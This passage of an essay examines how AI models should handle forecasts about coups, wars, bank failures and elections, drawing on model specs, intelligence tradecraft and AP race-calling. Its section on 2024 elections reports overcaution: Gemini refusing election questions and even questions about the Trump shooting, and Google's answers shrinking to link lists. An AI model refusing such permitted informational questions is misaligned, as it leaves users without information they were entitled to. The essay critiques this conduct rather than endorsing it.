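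OpenAI and Anthropic differ on whether an assistant may withhold an estimate. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, an assistant lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A well-founded estimate of a 90% chance that fighting will reach the user's town would surely be such information. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude keep its view to itself.

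The closest example in OpenAI's Model Spec concerns a user who asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. A good reply declines to give direct financial advice but offers to collect analysts' reports and set out the cases for and against buying. A reply that only explains why the assistant can't advise breaks the rule. Applied to an unfolding event, this example would support a signpost answer over a bare refusal, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should add a probability. The Spec also covers how to treat questions of fact, personal taste and morality, but a question about next week doesn't fit any of these categories.

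OpenAI has revised its Model Spec twice since the summer. An August update covered unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that in October the company reorganised the whole Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both values favour giving the odds and the reasons for them. Minimising harm includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, which favours declining to predict whether a struggling bank will fail.

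Designers most need guidance when these values conflict, as they do when a worried depositor asks for the odds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution leaves open a similar conflict between its caution about Claude's influence and its condemnation of vague answers. The Claude system prompts described earlier help prevent false denials, but they don't cover whether to give odds on an unfolding event.

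*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, offers draft text that such documents could adopt. It recommends that the assistant ask questions when context is missing, and give a recommendation when the user wants one and the assistant knows enough. For unusually consequential decisions, the assistant should also ask whether the user is deciding too fast, alone, or with too little information. The draft's test for when to challenge the user's framing is "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?"

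The draft took a couple of days to write, and it describes its conclusions as very tentative. It covers decisions and doesn't mention forecasts, but its test applies well to them too. A minister considering whether to recognise a new government might be grateful for the suggestion to wait a day and consult others, but someone who can hear gunfire would not be.

### Defaults for different questions

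The table below turns these arguments into defaults. "Range" means a span of probabilities, such as 20–40%.

| Example question | Stakes | Quality of information | What the user needs | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will today's summit go ahead? (Both leaders have arrived.) | Low | Independent reports agree | A quick answer | Verdict, with the time of the last check |
| Will the ceasefire hold until Friday? | Money or plans | Good reports, plus an active market or a tested forecasting record | Odds to compare with a price or a cost | Probability with reasons |
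| Will the fighting reach my district tonight? | Life and safety | Patchy, but similar cases give a rough guide | A decision within hours | Range, after any urgent safety advice |
| Will the fighting reach my district tonight? | Life and safety | Contradictory, with no useful past cases | A decision within hours | Signposts only, after any urgent safety advice |
| Will this border clash become a war? | Low, for a reader abroad | Patchy, but with a known base rate | Understanding | Range |
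| Who will lead the country a year from now? | Low | Hardly any evidence yet | Understanding | Signposts only |
| Will this bank fail by Monday? | High, for the user and for others | Any | Odds, though acting on them could cause the failure | Signposts only, with facts such as the limit on deposit insurance |

The threshold for giving a verdict also rises with the harm a wrong one could do, so no row in the table combines a verdict with danger to life.

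A range should come from real disagreement between reasonable methods. The assistant might compare two different sets of past cases, or make several separate forecasts and report the spread. Widening the range just to avoid being wrong makes it useless, and giving a range as wide as 5% to 95% amounts to declining to predict.

Users often need only a range. Suppose someone would leave a city if the chance of fighting were above 5%. A range of 10–30% is enough for them to decide, because every number in it is above 5%. The exact probability matters only if the user's threshold falls inside the range.

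Declining to answer the bank question is the hardest refusal to defend. A depositor whose savings exceed the insured limit needs the odds as much as the resident does, and withholding them protects the other depositors but leaves that person worse off. The assistant should at least be open about declining, for example by writing "I'm not going to estimate this, because predictions can contribute to bank runs", and then give every relevant fact, including what the regulator has announced. If a market already publishes odds, the assistant may as well quote them and name the source, since the user can see them anyway.

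### A trader

A trader asks, "Will the ceasefire hold until Friday? The market has it at 70%." A contract on that market costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the ceasefire holds.

No AI system in the ForecastBench data was demonstrably more accurate than market prices, so when the assistant and the market disagree, the assistant is more likely to be wrong. It should make its own estimate before looking at the price, then combine the two. If a contract trades at 70 cents, the assistant's estimate is 55%, and it gives the market twice as much weight, the result is (70 + 70 + 55) / 3, or 65%. Selling the contract at 70 cents would then earn an average of 5 cents, which fees and a small error in the estimate could easily cancel.

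> "As of 2 p.m., the market price implies a 70% chance that the ceasefire holds until Friday. Before looking at the price, I'd have said 55%, mainly because both sides reported shelling this morning. Markets have usually been at least as accurate as AI forecasts, so I'd put it at about 65%. That's too close to the price for me to say the market is wrong."

The reply includes both estimates and the reason they differ, so a trader who knows the shelling reports are false can discard the lower one. It contains no advice on what to buy, in keeping with OpenAI's Acme example.

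If thousands of traders get the same answer from an assistant, they may move the price. When the next user asks, the assistant would then treat the new price as fresh evidence, though it partly reflects its earlier replies. Developers can limit this by recording the estimate made without the price and checking whether the estimate and the price drift together.

### A resident in danger

A resident of a city near a front line writes at 5 p.m., "They're shelling the eastern suburbs. Should I leave tonight?" A curfew starts at 8 p.m., and the city's emergency service says the western road is open.

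Suppose being caught in the fighting would be 20 times as bad for this person as leaving unnecessarily. Leaving is then worthwhile if the chance of fighting reaching the district is above 1 in 20, or 5%. The assistant finds that in similar offensives, attackers who shelled a city's suburbs entered the city the same night in 10% to 30% of cases, depending on which offensives it counts.

> "If you can travel, I'd leave by the western road well before the 8 p.m. curfew. I think there's roughly a 10–30% chance that fighting will reach your district tonight, which is high enough to justify going. The emergency service listed the road as open at 4:40, but I'd check its channel again before setting out. If the road closes, I'd stay indoors on a low floor, away from windows. Is there anything that would make it hard for you to leave?"

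The advice comes first because the resident may not read any further. Following Forethought's draft, the assistant gives a recommendation, but it asks its question last so that the resident gets help without having to answer. The answer could still change the decision. If the resident is caring for a parent who can't travel safely, leaving is much more harmful. The threshold might then be 20%, in the middle of the range, and the assistant should say that the decision is close and name the developments that would settle it, such as troops crossing the river.

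If the road itself were under fire, the assistant would have to compare two dangers. It shouldn't recommend leaving just because staying is risky.

### A user who insists on "just a number"

If a user asks whether peace talks will succeed and adds, "No lecture. Just a number," a short reply can still include nearly everything that makes a forecast honest.

> "About 35% for a signed agreement by December 31. It's a rough estimate: 20% or 50% would also fit the reports."

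The assistant gives the number first and specifies in the same sentence what event it applies to, because the user didn't define success or give a date. The second sentence prevents the user from mistaking a rough estimate for a precise one. The assistant can give its reasons if the user asks.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives an example of a user who demands that the assistant pick a side in a debate. The assistant may flip an imaginary coin and announce the result, which works as a joke because the user can see that the choice is random. But users can't tell an invented percentage from a considered one, so an assistant that has no estimate must not make up a number. If a base rate exists, the assistant can offer that: "I can't improve on the base rate, which is about 30%." If there isn't one, it should say that it has no number worth giving and name the one development that would change that.

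If the user replies "Stop hedging. Yes or no?", the estimate should still be 35%, because nothing about the talks has changed. The assistant can say "Probably no. I'd put the chance of yes at 35%", which answers the question without presenting the forecast as certain.

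## Writing an answer built on signposts, with a coup as the example

Most people who ask whether a coup will succeed keep following the news after they close the chat. Signposts show them which reports would matter and whether each would raise or lower the odds. Intelligence analysts have written answers with signposts for decades. Their rules suit an AI assistant well, although there is little evidence that the method makes forecasts more accurate.

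### Where the method comes from

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 2009 handbook of analytic techniques, describes one called "indicators or signposts of change". An analyst writes down several ways a situation could develop, lists the events to expect in each case, and rechecks the lists as reports come in. The analyst has to write the lists before the reports arrive, because someone who decides on Sunday morning that a televised speech by the president would count against the plotters can't easily dismiss the speech that night.

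The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees US intelligence agencies, which must also follow its *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Under the directive, analysts should separate what sources reported from their own assumptions, assess alternative outcomes, and identify indicators that would change their judgments. They should not "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". So the directive doesn't support an assistant that lists signposts to avoid giving its estimate.

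One of its rules is especially useful for chat replies. An analyst must not state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. Likelihood is about the event, while confidence is about the evidence behind the estimate.

Suppose two coups each have a 50% chance of success. In one, reporters have spoken to commanders on both sides and found the army evenly split. In the other, the only information is the soldiers' broadcast, and the 50% is the historical average. The second estimate could easily change to 20% or 80% by evening. "I have low confidence that the coup is likely to succeed" leaves the reader unsure whether the chance is low or the evidence is thin. Two separate sentences are clearer: "The chance is about even. I have little to go on beyond the soldiers' broadcast." The National Intelligence University found that senior officials had the same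 trouble when an assessment combined likelihood and confidence in one sentence.

### Whether the techniques improve judgment

For the 2016 RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce reviewed 63 intelligence papers. Eighteen of them visibly used a structured technique, such as alternative scenarios or a set of indicators. Those papers covered a wider range of outcomes, while most of the others assumed current trends would continue. The researchers didn't check which papers turned out to be right.

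The earlier experiments it cites had mixed results. In a 2000 study, structured hypothesis testing clearly improved military analysts' accuracy in one trial and had little effect in another. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported two experiments in which writing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders of scenarios answer that agencies use them to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen.

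A controlled test by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, is more discouraging. Fifty British intelligence analysts estimated the chances that a detained person belonged to each of four invented tribes, given the tribes' relative sizes and 12 facts about the person. Half used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which involves rating how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. The other half worked however they liked and were slightly more accurate.

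The technique's scoring may explain part of this. It adds up the evidence against each hypothesis and ignores the evidence for it. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, a hypothesis with four pieces of strong supporting evidence and one strong contradiction ranks below a hypothesis with almost no support and one mild contradiction. The technique also doesn't make analysts consider base rates.

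Adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterward so that they added up to 100%, and then averaging across analysts, did help. It cut the average error by 61%. An assistant can estimate the chance of every outcome several times, then adjust and average its estimates in the same way, all in seconds. But the experiment gave the analysts every number they needed, and nobody has those numbers on the first morning of a coup.

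Other reviewers disagree about how bad the record is. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* found moderate to strong evidence for three of 12 techniques. *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argued that nobody knows whether the techniques help. A method that makes analysts less overconfident may make them underconfident instead, and splitting a judgement into many small ones may add random error. Both risks apply to an AI assistant whose developers train it to be cautious and to fill in a template.

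*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes combining the techniques with probability forecasts instead of choosing between them. That seems right for an assistant too, because signposts show the user how an estimate should change, but the estimate has to come from base rates and tested forecasting.

### What readers understand by "likely"

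In 1951 a US intelligence estimate described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, later asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what odds they took the phrase to mean. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Directive 203 deals with this by fixing the meaning of each term.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
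| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A fixed scale helps only readers who have seen it, and an assistant's users haven't. Even readers who know the scale lose information, because the directive uses "likely" for both a 60% and a 79% chance. An aid organisation that evacuates its staff when the president's chance of staying in power falls below 70% should leave at 60% and stay at 79%, but the word "likely" doesn't distinguish the two.

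Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured this loss with 888,328 forecasts of world events. Rounding the forecasts to categories like those in the table made them less accurate. An assistant should therefore give the number or range, and can add the word if it makes the sentence easier to read.

### The parts of the answer

A full signpost answer has seven parts, and this order works for most questions:

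1. **Time of the last check.** Everything after it can go out of date, so it comes first. The same sentence can summarise the situation: "As of 11 a.m., soldiers say they have taken power and the government says they haven't."
2. **Confirmed facts.** These are things that several independent sources report, or that anyone can see for themselves, such as the broadcast.
3. **Disputed claims, with their sources.** The user needs to know who said the president was safe, because a minister and a foreign embassy have different reasons for saying it.
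4. **Possible outcomes.** Two or three are usually enough. They should include an untidy one, such as a stand-off, if it is realistic.
5. **The base rate.** If the assistant has a tested estimate of its own, it gives that too and says why it differs.
6. **Signposts.** Each one should make clear which outcome it favours.
7. **When to ask again.** A time, an event, or both.

The summary in the first sentence matters because many people won't read further. Directive 203 calls for a clear main message at the start, and Artner and colleagues doubted that senior officials would work through several opposing outcomes if a paper gave no clear bottom line. If the user is in danger, safety advice goes before all seven parts. If the user asks for one line, the time, the estimate and one signpost fit in it.

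### Choosing signposts

A useful signpost is observable, timely, and more likely under one outcome than another. Outsiders can't directly observe whether the presidential guard is still loyal, but they can see whether its commander appears on television beside the president. An election held on schedule four months later would be strong evidence that a coup had failed, but it comes too late for anyone deciding what to do tonight.

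The third condition is the one that makes a sign change the odds. Suppose a coup has an even chance of failing, and a certain sign appears in 80% of coups that fail and 20% of coups that succeed. Out of 100 such coups, 50 fail and 50 succeed. The sign appears in 40 of the failures and 10 of the successes. If the sign appears, the chance of failure is therefore 40 out of 50, or 80%.

Odds make the calculation quicker:

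odds after the sign = odds before × (how often failing coups show it ÷ how often successful coups show it)

Even odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying them by 4 (80% ÷ 20%) gives new odds of failure of 4 to 1, which is again 80%. If the chance of failure started at 60%, or 1.5 to 1, the same sign would raise the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

If a second sign is twice as common in failing coups as in successful ones, it turns odds of 4 to 1 into 8 to 1, or 89%. This multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent once the outcome is fixed. If a minister tells one reporter that the plotters are in custody and another that the army has retaken its bases, both reports come from the same source, so counting both at full strength would be a mistake.

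Pherson Associates (2012), a consultancy, defines an indicator of an event as a set of observable conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together without that event. Such an indicator is strong evidence when it appears, but it may almost never appear. Suppose one occurs in 10% of failing coups and 1% of successful ones. If the chance of failure starts at 50%, seeing the indicator raises it to 91%, while not seeing it lowers it only to 48%. A user who watches for that indicator alone will probably learn very little.

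A president's silence during a coup is informative only once he has had time to speak. Presidents under attack often hide, so suppose that within two hours, 20% of those who will survive have appeared in public, along with 5% of those who will fall. A president's absence at that point lowers an even chance of survival to 46%. If the figures are 80% and 10% by the twelfth hour, his absence then lowers the same even chance to 18%.

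These percentages are illustrative. There seems to be no dataset that records how often each sign accompanied success and failure, so an assistant has to estimate them itself. AI systems have done worse on conditional forecasts like these than on ordinary ones, which is a reason to choose signposts that clearly point to success or failure.

### Why coups depend on expectations

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains why some of the most prominent evidence in a coup is weak. Singh, a political scientist, interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana and concluded that most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each officer acts on what he expects the others to do. Plotters seize the television station mainly to convince the rest of the army that they have already won, which becomes true if enough officers believe it.

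The government has the same incentive to sound as if it is winning. Suppose 95% of governments that are about to defeat a coup say the situation is under control, and so do 80% of those that are about to fall. An observer who gave the coup an even chance of failing should raise that to only 54% after hearing the statement. The observer can learn more from actions that a losing side would find hard to fake, such as the president speaking from the station that the plotters held that morning.

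Singh's account also explains why an assistant's verdict could matter even though few of its users command troops. As soon as news of the Benin coup broke, social media accounts that support the region's military governments announced its success. If a popular assistant had replied "the president is finished", anyone could have posted a screenshot of it as the view of a neutral party. One assistant probably has a tiny effect on any one coup, and nobody seems to have measured it. But users lose very little when the assistant avoids a verdict, because a reply that gives odds and names both sides' claims is more informative and much less useful as propaganda.

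Powell and Thyne's first published dataset counts 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. That is almost exactly half, as in the longer count since 1946, even though the two teams define a coup differently. Singh adds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those from the middle ranks, which succeed more often than those from the lowest ranks.

News coverage gives a misleading impression of how often coup attempts succeed. Reports on Benin, such as AFP's *Benin government says has 'foiled' coup attempt* (2025), listed recent coups in Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Guinea and Guinea-Bissau, all countries where soldiers had taken power. Journalists have less reason to mention failed attempts, so an assistant that estimated the base rate from such lists would conclude that coups nearly always succeed.

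### Benin, December 7, 2025

The Benin coup attempt began in the dark and was over, for most purposes, by evening. Times are local.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. | Mutineers attack the home of the director of the president's military cabinet |
| 5:00 or 7:15 a.m. (accounts differ) | They attack the presidential palace, and the guard drives them off in under an hour |
| 9:00 a.m. | They hold the state television station, from which they announce that they have removed President Patrice Talon |
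| 11:09 a.m. | The interior minister says the armed forces have foiled the coup |
| Same day | Nigerian aircraft strike the mutineers' base, and loyal forces retake the station |
| 7:37 p.m. | ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, announces that it is sending troops |
| Evening | Talon speaks on state television |

The fight at the palace probably decided the outcome, but outsiders learned the details only later. Even officers in the fighting could not tell who was on which side. When mutineers attacked the army chief's house, the commander of the National Guard asked a unit to rescue the chief. The commander did not know that the unit had already joined the coup, and it abducted the chief when it arrived.

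By late morning, reporters had the broadcast and a set of statements that contradicted it, collected in DW's *Benin* (2025). A government spokesman told the news agency AP that "everything is fine", and a source told AFP that the soldiers controlled only the television station. A military source said the soldiers had taken neither Talon's residence nor the presidential offices. The French embassy reported gunfire at Camp Guezo, near the residence. Talon was also rumoured to have fled to the French embassy. One of his advisers told the BBC he was there, but according to IBTimes UK's *West Africa's Latest Coup Attempt* (2025), French diplomats denied it.

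#### Hour two

If the clock starts at 9 a.m., when the mutineers held the station, hour two is 11 a.m. This reply is a reconstruction because news reports don't give the exact time of every statement. It answers a reader abroad who asks, "Has Talon lost power in Benin?"

> "As of 11 a.m. in Cotonou, soldiers say they have removed President Talon, and the government says they haven't. The soldiers did appear on state television this morning, and the French embassy has reported gunfire near the president's residence. A source told AFP that the soldiers control only the television station, but I can't confirm that. Reports also conflict about where Talon is. He could keep power, lose it, or end up in a stand-off. About half of coup attempts since 1946 have succeeded. I think there's a 50–70% chance he is still president next Sunday, but that estimate could change quickly because nearly all the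 information so far comes from the two sides. A speech by Talon on state television would be a strong sign that the coup is failing, and a senior commander joining the soldiers would be a strong sign that it's working. I'd ask again at about 1 p.m., or sooner if either happens."

The range comes from two ways of treating the government's sources. If the assistant ignores them, it keeps the base rate of 50%. If it believes that the soldiers failed to take the residence, and guesses that this is twice as common in failing coups as in successful ones, the odds of failure become 2 to 1, or 67%, which the reply rounds up. An assistant whose coup forecasts nobody has tested should give only the base rate.

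Nine minutes later the interior minister declared victory. The reply was then missing the most important statement of the morning, but it was still accurate because it included the time it was written. The minister's statement should have raised the estimate only a little, since a government in trouble might well have said the same.

#### Hour twelve

A different kind of evidence was available by 9 p.m., when My African Magazine updated its report with Talon's televised address. Talon said that loyal forces had retaken all the positions and that the mutineers had fled with hostages. The magazine also reported that gunfire could still be heard that evening.

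> "As of 9 p.m. in Cotonou, the coup attempt has failed and President Talon is still in power. He spoke this evening on state television, which the soldiers controlled this morning. The government reports 14 arrests, and ECOWAS is sending troops to support it. People still heard gunfire this evening. Talon says the mutineers took hostages and that there were casualties, but he gave no numbers. This morning I put the chance that he'd still be president next Sunday at 50–70%. I now put it at about 95%, mainly because the government has the television station back. Fighting at another army base would lower my estimate. There's probably no need to check again before tomorrow morning."

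The first sentence gives a verdict only on what has already happened. The forecast goes no higher than 95%, the ceiling for an assistant without a long record of near-certain forecasts. The third paragraph follows Directive 203, which requires analysts to explain how a judgment differs from their earlier one. A user who acted on the morning's range deserves to know that it has changed and why. The answer no longer includes the general base rate, because that rate describes coups at the start and this one was nearly over.

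#### Day three

International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025) confirms that loyal forces regained control on the first day and that the suspected leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, remained at large. He was still free on the night of December 9.

> "The coup attempt in Benin failed on Sunday, and President Talon was still in office when I checked at 9 p.m. on Tuesday, December 9. The suspected leader, Pascal Tigri, is still at large. Nigeria's Senate today approved the deployment of troops to Benin. The next big test is whether April's presidential election goes ahead on schedule."

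This reply omits most of the seven parts because the user no longer needs them. No serious observer disputes who holds power, so listing possible outcomes would suggest false doubt. The election would have been a useless signpost on Sunday morning, but by Tuesday it is relevant to the question a reader is most likely to ask next.

### How signpost answers go wrong

The most common fault is probably vagueness. A user told to "watch whether the situation stabilises" could not say when that had happened. Professional analysts make the same mistake. Artner and colleagues found that most of the scenario papers in one of their samples had no concrete indicators, and that some indicators elsewhere were too general to detect or measure. A simple test is whether two people following the same news would agree that the sign had appeared, as they would with "Talon speaks on state television".

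Long lists of signposts produce false alarms. Suppose a coup is failing, but each sign of success on the assistant's list independently has a 20% chance of appearing anyway. The chance that at least one appears is 49% with three signs and 89% with ten, so a user who treats any one of the ten as decisive will very likely reach the wrong conclusion. Counting the signs doesn't solve this, because one strong sign can outweigh several weak ones. Two or three signposts are enough for most replies, with at least one for each main outcome.

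False balance presents unequal outcomes as if they were equal. At 9 p.m. in Benin, "the soldiers say they have taken power, while the government says they have not" would have reported the day's statements accurately but badly misled readers about the situation. A reader who gets three outcomes without odds may treat them as equally probable, or worry most about the most dramatic. Some scenario specialists still prefer to leave probabilities out, because they think stated odds draw attention away from outcomes that are plausible but seem less likely. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that named one outcome as the most likely and still set out two alternatives. They thought pretending that all three were equally probable would have served policymakers badly.

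The wording of a reply can also imply a verdict that the reply claims not to give. In "The minister confirmed that the army is in control, but the rogue soldiers still claim to have removed the president", the words "confirmed", "rogue" and "still claim" favor the government. "The regime insists it is clinging on" favors the soldiers. An assistant can avoid most of this bias by using "says" for both sides and leaving out "rogue".

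The choice of signposts can also imply a verdict. In the earlier example, the sign had an even chance of appearing and would move the chance of failure from 50% to either 80% or 20%. Those two numbers must average 50%, because an assistant that expected the news to raise its estimate should have raised it already. If a reply puts the chance of failure at 50% but every development it lists as plausible would make the president's survival more likely, either the list is incomplete or the assistant's real estimate is higher than 50%, in which case it should state the higher number.

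## Handling an election from campaign to final result

An election is easier to report on than a coup because it has a timetable and ends in a count. But an assistant should still answer "Who's winning?" differently at each stage, with polls during the campaign, vote totals on election night, and the winner's name once the result is clear.

| Stage | The assistant can state | It should not state |
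|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Candidates, voting rules, polls, and odds with a date | Who will win |
| Voting day | Where and when to vote, and confirmed problems at polling places | Who is ahead, based on exit polls or queues |
| Count | Current totals, how many ballots remain and where, and whether anyone has called the race | That the leader has won |
| Called race | The winner, and who made the call | That the result is official |
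| Dispute or recount | The margin, who is contesting it and on what grounds | That the outcome is wide open just because someone contests it |
| Certification | The official result | That the race is still undecided |

Assistants can get even the stage of an election wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the 2026 US midterms as November 4 instead of November 3, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*. Races held on the same day can also be at different stages. A governor's race on the East Coast may have a winner while people in California are still voting, so the assistant has to check the stage of the race the user asked about.

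The case for withholding odds is strongest while the polls are open, because a forecast could still persuade someone to stay at home. However, the evidence that this happens comes mostly from a game. An assistant can repeat a forecast from before voting began, with its date, but shouldn't update it from exit polls. The news agency AP left the group that runs US exit polls after 2016, partly because interviews at polling places miss people who vote early, who made up about 70% of voters in 2020.

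### How the Associated Press names a winner

The United States has no national body that collects and publishes election results, and official certification typically takes weeks. The Associated Press (AP) collects and publishes results in the meantime. *How and why the AP declares winners on election night* (Sweedler, 2025) describes how AP reporters gather totals from county and precinct officials and update the count as many as 21,000 times an hour.

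AP calls a race when it is certain that no trailing candidate can catch the leader. Its analysts look at how many ballots remain, where they come from, and how people cast them. Since 2020, Democrats have been more likely than Republicans to vote by mail, so an early Republican lead may shrink in a state that counts mail ballots last but could be the start of a comfortable win in a state that counts them first. For the closest and most important races, everyone on the decision team has to agree on the call (Meir, 2024, *How does AP call races?*).

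WBUR's *How the AP calls election winners* gives the agency's rules in more detail. AP never calls a race before the last scheduled closing time for its polls. After that, an uncalled race falls into one of two groups:

- **Too early to call** means that officials are still counting ordinary ballots, however small the gap between the candidates.
- **Too close to call** means that only provisional ballots and late-arriving absentee ballots are left, and there is still no clear winner.

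AP may also decline to call a race when the top two candidates are within half a percentage point of each other. An assistant should distinguish "too early to call" from "too close to call", because a user who hears "too early" can expect more votes to settle the race, perhaps within hours, while "too close" often means waiting for a recount.

AP calls some lopsided races as soon as the polls close, using a survey of voters and the state's voting history, though it says its calls are not projections. Forecasts use the same kinds of evidence, but AP has to be more certain of the result before it calls a race.

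AP took four days to name Joe Biden the winner of the 2020 presidential election, making the call at 11:26 a.m. on Saturday, November 7. Biden had overtaken Donald Trump in Pennsylvania, the decisive state, on Friday morning, and many of the remaining ballots there came from areas that favoured Biden. An assistant that reported only "no call yet" on Friday afternoon would have been correct, but it would have left out the useful information that Biden was very likely to win. It could have included both if it presented the second as its own estimate and not as a call.

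AP takes the same approach to control of Congress. It waits until it has called 218 seats for one party before declaring that the party has won the House of Representatives, and doesn't use a national model to predict the winner. If an assistant is asked "Who won the House?" before then, it should say that neither party has reached 218, give the current number of called seats, and then add odds if it has good ones.

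A candidate's statement doesn't settle a race. If someone declares victory early, AP reports the declaration, makes clear that it has not named a winner, and explains why. It may take a concession into account, but candidates can withdraw concessions.

AP will call a race that is heading for a recount if the lead is too large for a recount to overturn. Of more than 30 statewide recounts since 2000, three changed the winner, each in a race decided by only hundreds of votes. The overall rate of about one in ten therefore overstates the chance of a reversal in most disputes. In Wisconsin in 2020, Biden led by less than one percentage point but by more than 20,000 votes, so AP called the state. A recount in the state's two largest counties then added 87 votes to his lead. When a user asks whether a recount could change a result, an assistant should first check how many votes separate the candidates.

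### Florida in 2000

The US television networks called Florida twice in one night and withdrew both calls. Shortly before 8 p.m. Eastern time on November 7, 2000, they began calling the state for Al Gore, while people in its western Panhandle, which is an hour behind, could still vote. They withdrew that call about two hours later. After 2 a.m. they called Florida, and with it the presidency, for George W. Bush. Gore phoned Bush to concede, then phoned again to take it back, and before dawn the networks withdrew their second call. After weeks of recounts and lawsuits, Bush's official margin was 537 votes out of nearly six million.

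AP's current rule on poll closing times would have prevented the first call. AP judged the margin too small to say who had won, so it did not join the second call.

The networks agreed largely because they shared data from a single consortium, the Voter News Service. An assistant that counted how many networks had called Florida would have named the wrong winner in the evening, and after 2 a.m. it would have presented a race still in doubt as settled. AP ignores other organisations' calls when it makes its own. An assistant has no count of its own, so it has to rely on someone else's call, but it can report a disagreement: "Five networks have called Florida for Bush. AP hasn't, because it considers the margin too close."

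### Why the method doesn't work for a coup

Calling races is a form of selective prediction with a very high confidence threshold. AP's accuracy in recent general elections has been above 99.9%. In the 2024 primaries it got two of more than 2,500 contested races wrong, both for seats in state legislatures. By Chow's rule, a threshold of 99.9% makes sense if a wrong call does a thousand times as much harm as withholding one. The ratio may be even higher for presidential races, and AP's threshold for those races can't be inferred from its average accuracy, because most of the races it calls are easy.

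AP can be this strict because it rarely has to abstain for long. As the count continues, it calls nearly every race within days or, at worst, weeks. Its coverage therefore ends up close to 100% without a lower standard, and the only downside of abstaining is the delay.

A coup has no equivalent of a vote count. Once the polls close in an election, voters have made their choices, and the only remaining doubt is about what they chose. The number of uncounted ballots also limits how far a trailing candidate can catch up. On the first day of a coup, commanders can still change sides, and nobody can tell how much help the losing side might receive. In Benin, Nigerian aircraft joined the fight hours after the mutineers appeared on television. No official certifies the winner of a coup either. An assistant that waited for 99.9% certainty might say nothing for days, and by then most of the people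 asking would already have had to act. For coups, an assistant needs to give probabilities and developments to watch for, which AP doesn't need to do when it calls elections.

The method also fails when nobody can trust or finish the count. The officers who took power in Guinea-Bissau in effect annulled an election, so an assistant that waited for the last ballots would have waited indefinitely. In such a country, the assistant should treat the official totals as one side's claim and name the body that published them.

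### From blocked questions to live results

In 2024 the companies mostly handled elections by having their assistants avoid the subject. Google began restricting election questions in Gemini that March, first in the United States and India. It did so "out of an abundance of caution on such an important topic", according to *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* (Field, 2024). Under the same policy, Gemini later refused questions about the shooting of Donald Trump.

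Starting on Election Day, ChatGPT showed people who asked for results a message encouraging them to check AP, Reuters or their election board (OpenAI, 2024). About two million responses included this message on that day and the next.

Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer questions about the midterms. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) says that ChatGPT now shows AP's live vote counts for U.S. and Brazilian elections after polls close, but that election officials remain the authority on certified results. Richardson (2026) writes in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google brought AP's real-time results into its search engine, its AI summaries and the Gemini app.

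With live data, an assistant no longer has to piece together a result from news pages published at different times. But OpenAI's announcement mentions vote counts, not race calls, and a model given only vote counts may treat the leading candidate as the winner, a mistake AP's procedure is designed to prevent. Developers should therefore supply the status of the race ("called", "too early" or "too close") along with the totals, and have the assistant include that status in its answer.

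The US organisation States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries for *AI and Elections* (2026). Around February 2, many of Google's answers to election questions shrank from an average of about 225 words to a list of links, while spot checks suggested that other topics kept their summaries. When the researchers asked Google's AI why, its response included accuracy and making search easier to monetise, but a model's output is weak evidence of its maker's motives.

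*An update on our election safeguards*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, reports a test of whether Claude looks for current information. Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three wordings. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of the 600-odd prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Both models therefore usually ran the kind of search that ChatGPT skipped after the raid on Caracas. The test did not measure whether their answers were right.

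### What the midterm studies tested

Researchers and journalists ran several large tests of assistants before the November 2026 midterms. Most tests checked facts that voters need, such as deadlines and the names of candidates. None has a published score for forecasts of who would win, so their error rates don't show how well assistants forecast elections. The closest thing to a forecasting test is still the informal one in which ten chatbots predicted who would win the House and the Senate.

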